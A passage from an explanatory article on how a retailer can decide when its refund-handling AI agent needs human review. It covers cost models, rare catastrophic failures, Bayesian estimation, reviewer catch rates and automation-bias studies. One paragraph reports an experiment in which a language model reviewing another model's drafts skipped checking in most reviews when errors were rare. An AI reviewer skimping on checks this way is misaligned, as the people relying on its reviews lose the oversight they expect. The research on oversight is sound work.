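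The rule also assumes that one mistake doesn't cause others. If version B wrongly marks an item as returned, it may later sell stock that doesn't exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a similar cost model. When unreviewed errors lead to more errors, reviewing some actions can be cheaper than reviewing all or none. In one example, the harm from an unreviewed action starts at about a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

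### Failures too costly to average

Average loss is a poor guide when a single failure could bankrupt the company. Suppose version B can issue refunds in bulk when the retailer recalls a product. In one case in 5 million, it refunds every recent customer by mistake, at a cost of $5 million. That adds only $1 to the average loss per case. Reviewing every case would save 70 cents per case and cost $3, so this risk would not justify review under the review rule.

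But the retailer handles 600,000 requests a year, so it has an 11% chance of such a failure within a year and a 45% chance within five. If it has $2 million in reserves, the average doesn't make the risk acceptable, because the retailer wouldn't survive the failure to collect the savings from the good years. A company with $2 billion in reserves could treat the same risk as an ordinary cost.

Testing can't rule out a failure this rare, because showing with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 5 million cases would take about 15 million tests without a failure. Limiting the loss is much easier. The retailer could take the bulk tool away from version B, or require approval only for bulk refunds, which would cost $60 a year if there are 20 of them. A daily limit on total payments, set in the payment software, would limit the loss whatever version B's failure rate is.

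Lonkar sets a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a wrong account number. About 3,000 error-free tests are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate of one kind of error is below 0.1%. To have the same confidence in seven such limits at once, the company needs about 4,900 error-free tests if it divides the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion equally among the limits.

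### Combining tests with live cases

So far, the failure rate p has come from the offline tests alone. Once version B is live, the retailer also has audited live cases, which are better evidence. It can combine the two by giving each test a fraction of the weight of a live case, a method statisticians call a power prior. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) explains that a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 counts them equally with the new data.

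The calculation starts with a prior, which describes what the retailer believes before seeing any results. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior is a common choice when it knows almost nothing, and it counts as half a failure and half a success. If w is the weight on the tests, the estimate is:

estimated failure rate = (0.5 + w × test failures + live failures) ÷ (1 + w × tests + live cases)

Suppose version B fails 3 of 300 tests and the retailer gives each test one-tenth the weight of a live case. The tests then count as 0.3 failures in 30 cases, and the estimated failure rate is 0.8 ÷ 31, or 2.6%, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 10%. After 15 failures in 1,000 reviewed live cases, the estimate is 15.8 ÷ 1,031, or 1.5%, with a range of 0.9% to 2.4%. There is now about a 90% chance that the true rate is above the 1.1% break-even, so the retailer should keep reviewing these refunds.

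The first estimate is much higher than the 1% in the tests because the prior still has a large influence. The retailer could use a better-informed prior. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the average of its prior from public evaluation results and gives the prior the weight of two cases. If the retailer's earlier agents failed 1.5% of the time, such a prior would give 1.0% after the tests, just below the break-even rate. Whether version B started with or without review would then depend on the choice of prior. After the 1,000 live cases, both priors give 1.5%.

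The weight on the tests also matters less as live evidence accumulates. The final estimate would be 1.4% at full weight and 1.5% at zero weight. By then, the completeness of the live count matters more. If the 15 failures are only those that clerks noticed, and clerks catch 70%, there were probably about 21, and the true rate is closer to 2.2%. The retailer should take its live count from a careful audit, not from the clerks' ordinary approvals.

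### Learning the weight from past releases

One-tenth was an assumption, but a company with several past releases can estimate the weight from how far its test results were from the live rates. If tests were a random sample of live cases, 300 tests at a 1% failure rate would typically miss the live rate by about 0.57 percentage points. Suppose the retailer's past tests actually missed by 1.8 points, calculated as a root mean square. Then:

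weight = 0.57² ÷ 1.8² ≈ 0.1

300 tests have been about as informative as 30 live cases. If the misses had been only 0.8 points, the weight would be about 0.5.

A weight estimated from a few releases is rough. With five past releases, a calculated weight of 0.1 is consistent with a true weight anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.26, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. The retailer can also give different kinds of test different weights, which the statistical software package *hdbayes* (2025) supports. The retailer would probably give replayed requests more weight than invented ones. A lower weight doesn't correct tests that are always too optimistic, so if live rates are usually double the test rates, the retailer should double the test rate before applying the weight.

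### One task at a time

A good quarter is evidence only about the work version B did in that quarter. Suppose the retailer audits 5,000 refunds under $100 and finds 20 failures. That is strong evidence about small refunds, but if the retailer had only 40 refunds above $1,000, all correct, the failure rate for large refunds could still be as high as 7%. If each failure on a large refund loses $1,200, review saves more than it costs at any failure rate above 0.36%, so large refunds should stay under review.

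Good results on one task may not predict results on another. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which about 90% of participants did better at generating creative ideas with GPT-4. On a business problem outside GPT-4's competence, those who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't. Newer models can do more, but a company still has to find out which tasks its own agent does badly. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), about AI in research, recommends lighter oversight only in fields where people have checked an agent extensively.

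Some tasks will also look safe by luck. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of getting through 100 audited cases without a mistake. If the retailer has ten such tasks and drops review for those with no mistakes in the quarter, it will drop review for about four, though they are no safer than the other six. It should decide beforehand how many cases to audit for each task before dropping review, and include a busy season if requests change then. After dropping review, it should keep auditing a random sample to catch any rise in the failure rate.

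### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The example assumed that clerks catch 70% of version B's mistakes. Experiments suggest the real figure varies widely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and researchers have found both.

The most direct evidence on the share caught comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The share of those 12 that the radiologists still rated correctly is roughly h in the review rule:

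| Radiologists' experience | Correct despite a wrong suggestion | Break-even failure rate in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 1.6% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 3.8% |

When the suggestions were right, all three groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. Refunds are easier to check than mammograms, so the retailer's clerks may do better. If they don't, the higher break-even rates still don't justify running version B without review. At a failure rate of 3% and h = 0.2, the expected cost is $12.60 with review and $12 without, compared with $10 for a clerk working alone.

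Training doesn't eliminate overreliance on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

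Only half of the cases contained errors, and about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better alone.

Reviewers may also fail to distinguish good advice from bad when they have been warned. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received recommendations from an AI system that used gender and nationality, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Others received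 recommendations from a system that ignored both. Worryingly, the warning made no difference. Participants followed the two systems equally often, in 55% of cases according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. People choosing at random would agree with a system about half the time, so 55% hardly suggests that participants followed the recommendations blindly.

Other evidence is more favourable. In a randomized trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported that 6.5% of a language model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. They usually identified these, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with the model's help. Because the cardiologists reported the fabrications themselves, the 6.5% may leave out some they missed. Expert quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also used AI advice well. They abandoned a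 correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7% of the time and missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from a correct one. However, they gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

Consulting AI may also make managers' forecasts worse. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Because the study used only one company's shares, the result depends heavily on how that price happened to move, and the ChatGPT group might have been more accurate if it had risen sharply.

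### Attention when mistakes are rare

In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas a clerk reviewing version B's refunds would find a mistake in fewer than 1 in 100. The clerk would soon learn that approving a refund is nearly always right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed fault seem remote, even for someone who means to be careful.

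Replacing the clerk with a second AI system doesn't necessarily help. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one language model reviewed another's drafts in 540 separate sessions, and was told how often the drafts were wrong. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, when a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30 minutes, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. The reviewer mostly followed the time estimates it was given, so a company that wants thorough checks for rare errors has to make those checks quick or instruct the reviewer to do them anyway. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave.

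The retailer can measure how many wrong refunds its clerks catch by adding some deliberately wrong ones to their work and stopping payment on any they approve. If they catch 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 82%. The break-even failure rate is then between 0.9% and 1.4%. The planted mistakes should be as hard to spot as real ones, and rare enough that clerks don't start looking for them. Lonkar also recommends counting the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change and the cases they can't resolve.

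Changing how people are paid may also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a different incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance among 180 participants, but it warns that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse. For example, a bonus for every rejected refund would probably lead to many wrongful rejections.

### Showing confidence and accuracy figures

Evidence is mixed on whether telling reviewers how reliable an agent is helps them check the right cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Zhang and others in which people were more likely to accept recommendations with high confidence scores. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. An overall accuracy figure may help even less. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*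 (2026) knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they reached only 49.8% accuracy after seeing its answers. With explanations, their accuracy was 48.8%, though they became more confident. The test statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

A warning tied to the individual case seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which helped. The light could do harm when all three models make the same mistake. The quiz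 teams did worse when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

The largest of these experiments suggests that confidence scores are more useful for deciding who handles a case than for informing the person who does. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had 1,501 members of the public judge whether statements were true while seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, while always following GPT-4o would have given 73.3%. But participants did worse than GPT-4o when it was confident, mostly because they trusted their own judgment too much, and better than it when it was unsure.

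From these results, Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of several ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

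The results of a second experiment, with new participants, were within 1.6 percentage points of every prediction. The participants were not professionals, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus, but the retailer could use the same method. The retailer would measure how often clerks are right at each level of version B's confidence, then send them only the cases at levels where they are right more often than version B. It would need to update this division of cases when the model changes. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, handing some cases to people would improve accuracy only negligibly over full automation.

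### A forecast record for the board

A company's board can't inspect every refund, but it can require the company's record of releases to show how good its forecasts have been. For each type of task, the team enters a predicted failure rate and a range before release, and someone outside the team adds the rate from audited live cases 90 days later. For version B, the record might look like this:

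| Type of refund | Predicted failure rate and 95% range | Audited live failures | Realised rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 0.5% (0.2–1.1%) | 12 in 2,000 | 0.6% | 1.2 times too low |
| Damaged item | 0.8% (0.3–1.8%) | 24 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 3 times too low |
| Change of mind | 2.0% (0.9–3.8%) | 5 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4 times too high |
| Any refund above $1,000 | 1.0% (0.1–6%) | 0 in 40 | Too few cases | Not yet known |

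Two of the first three forecasts were badly wrong for their type of task, and both errors affect the level of reliance. A report with only the total would make the forecasts look accurate, because together they imply 38 failures and the audit found 41. At a loss of $400 per failure, refunds for damaged items should go back to needing approval, while version B could handle change-of-mind refunds alone. Large refunds stay under review until there are enough of them to judge.

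The record should also include the level of reliance for each task, the name of the person who approved that level and the share of planted mistakes that reviewers caught. Without that last figure, the board could not tell whether a clerk's approval was preventing many failures or few.

The retailer should check its predicted ranges as well as its predicted rates. If it makes 12 forecasts a year with well-calibrated 95% ranges, and the forecast errors are independent, there is only about a 2% chance that three or more of the actual rates will fall outside their ranges. If the board sees three such misses in a year, it should assume that the ranges are too narrow. Until the team has corrected them, the retailer should set each level of reliance using the top of the predicted range instead of the middle.
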